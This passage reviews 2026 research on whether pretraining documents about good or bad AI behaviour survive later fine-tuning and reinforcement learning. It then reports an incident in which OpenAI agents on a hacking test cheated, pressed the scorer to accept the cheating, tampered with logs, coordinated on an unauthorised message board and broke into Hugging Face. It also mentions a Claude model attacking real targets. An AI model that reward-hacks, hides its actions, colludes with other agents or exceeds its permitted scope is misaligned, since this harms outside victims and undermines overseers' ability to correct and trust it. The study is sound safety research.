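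The difference lasted through SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, though not as well as the one with good examples. This goes against the idea that a model takes on whatever behaviour its training text describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

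The amount of text mattered little. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining took about a tenth as many documents as adding them throughout. After further training, the misaligned rate was 15.2% with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. But the questions were simple, the models were small, and none were trained with rewards for correct answers.

### Does the effect of texts survive reasoning training?

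OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, includes that missing step. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained two copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, one on the good examples and the other on the bad. A third copy got neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

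The documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy with good examples still did best and the one with bad examples worst, but the gaps were smaller. On more varied conversations, these two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither. When the three copies acted as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks, they did not differ significantly on average.

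On the conversation and agent tests, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. Scores improved with more reinforcement learning on every conversation test except one about blackmail. This is evidence that rewarding correct answers needn't damage a model's values, and that content doesn't always matter more than the amount of training. The improvement may partly reflect better reasoning, since one of the tests also penalises factual errors. The researchers also didn't check whether the models had become better at noticing when they were being tested. On the multiple-choice questions, scores stayed level or fell slightly for the copies with good examples or none.

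#### A few later examples can outweigh millions of words

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later training can override such documents. The researchers invented a task in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading voyage. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave all the models supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

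| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it when 2% of examples favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The 2% amounts to 164 examples. The paper gives their total length as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but both are a tiny fraction of 190 million. Across models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, changing the SFT examples had a larger effect than changing the number of documents, even by a large amount. In a model with four billion parameters, the documents had no effect at any amount tried, so size partly determines whether a model can use them.

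A user who only talked to the model would not have noticed the change. The models trained on the charter could still explain it and said they preferred following rules to making a profit.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence as well. In another model, reading about the charter raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without reasoning. Following the charter and seeking profit earned the same reward, but picking the cheapest option may be easier to learn than applying several rules. With reasoning on, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the most profitable option anyway.

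Jose and Stastny found something similar with reward hacking. To test whether documents could replace the inoculation prompt, they trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that describe cheating on tests as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, even in a debate. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

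They think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views, an association the model didn't yet have, did shape what it learned later. Texts therefore seem to add new associations more easily than they replace old ones. A sentence in the training prompt can work even when 200 million tokens of earlier text do not.

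### What happened when frontier agents pursued a score?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

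The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title reports that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated with each other, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

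Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents' reasoning correctly described the attack as out of scope. They also cite an Anthropic report about a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after persuading itself that they were simulated.

We might fear this behaviour from training that rewards only results. The agents worked on the scoring program instead of the task, much as models do in reward-hacking experiments, but with real victims. This makes the risk from such training harder to dismiss as a product of artificial tests.

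The incident doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. Nobody has published the same test on a smaller model with the same training, or on an equally large model without reinforcement learning. Greater capability could also explain part of what happened, because a weaker model might have tried the same attack and failed. Even if reinforcement learning was responsible, the cause could be a few faulty tasks that rewarded cheating rather than outcome rewards in general.

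METR has called for investigations that could settle this. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether it appeared suddenly. OpenAI could help by rerunning the test in a secure environment on checkpoints from before, during and after reinforcement learning.
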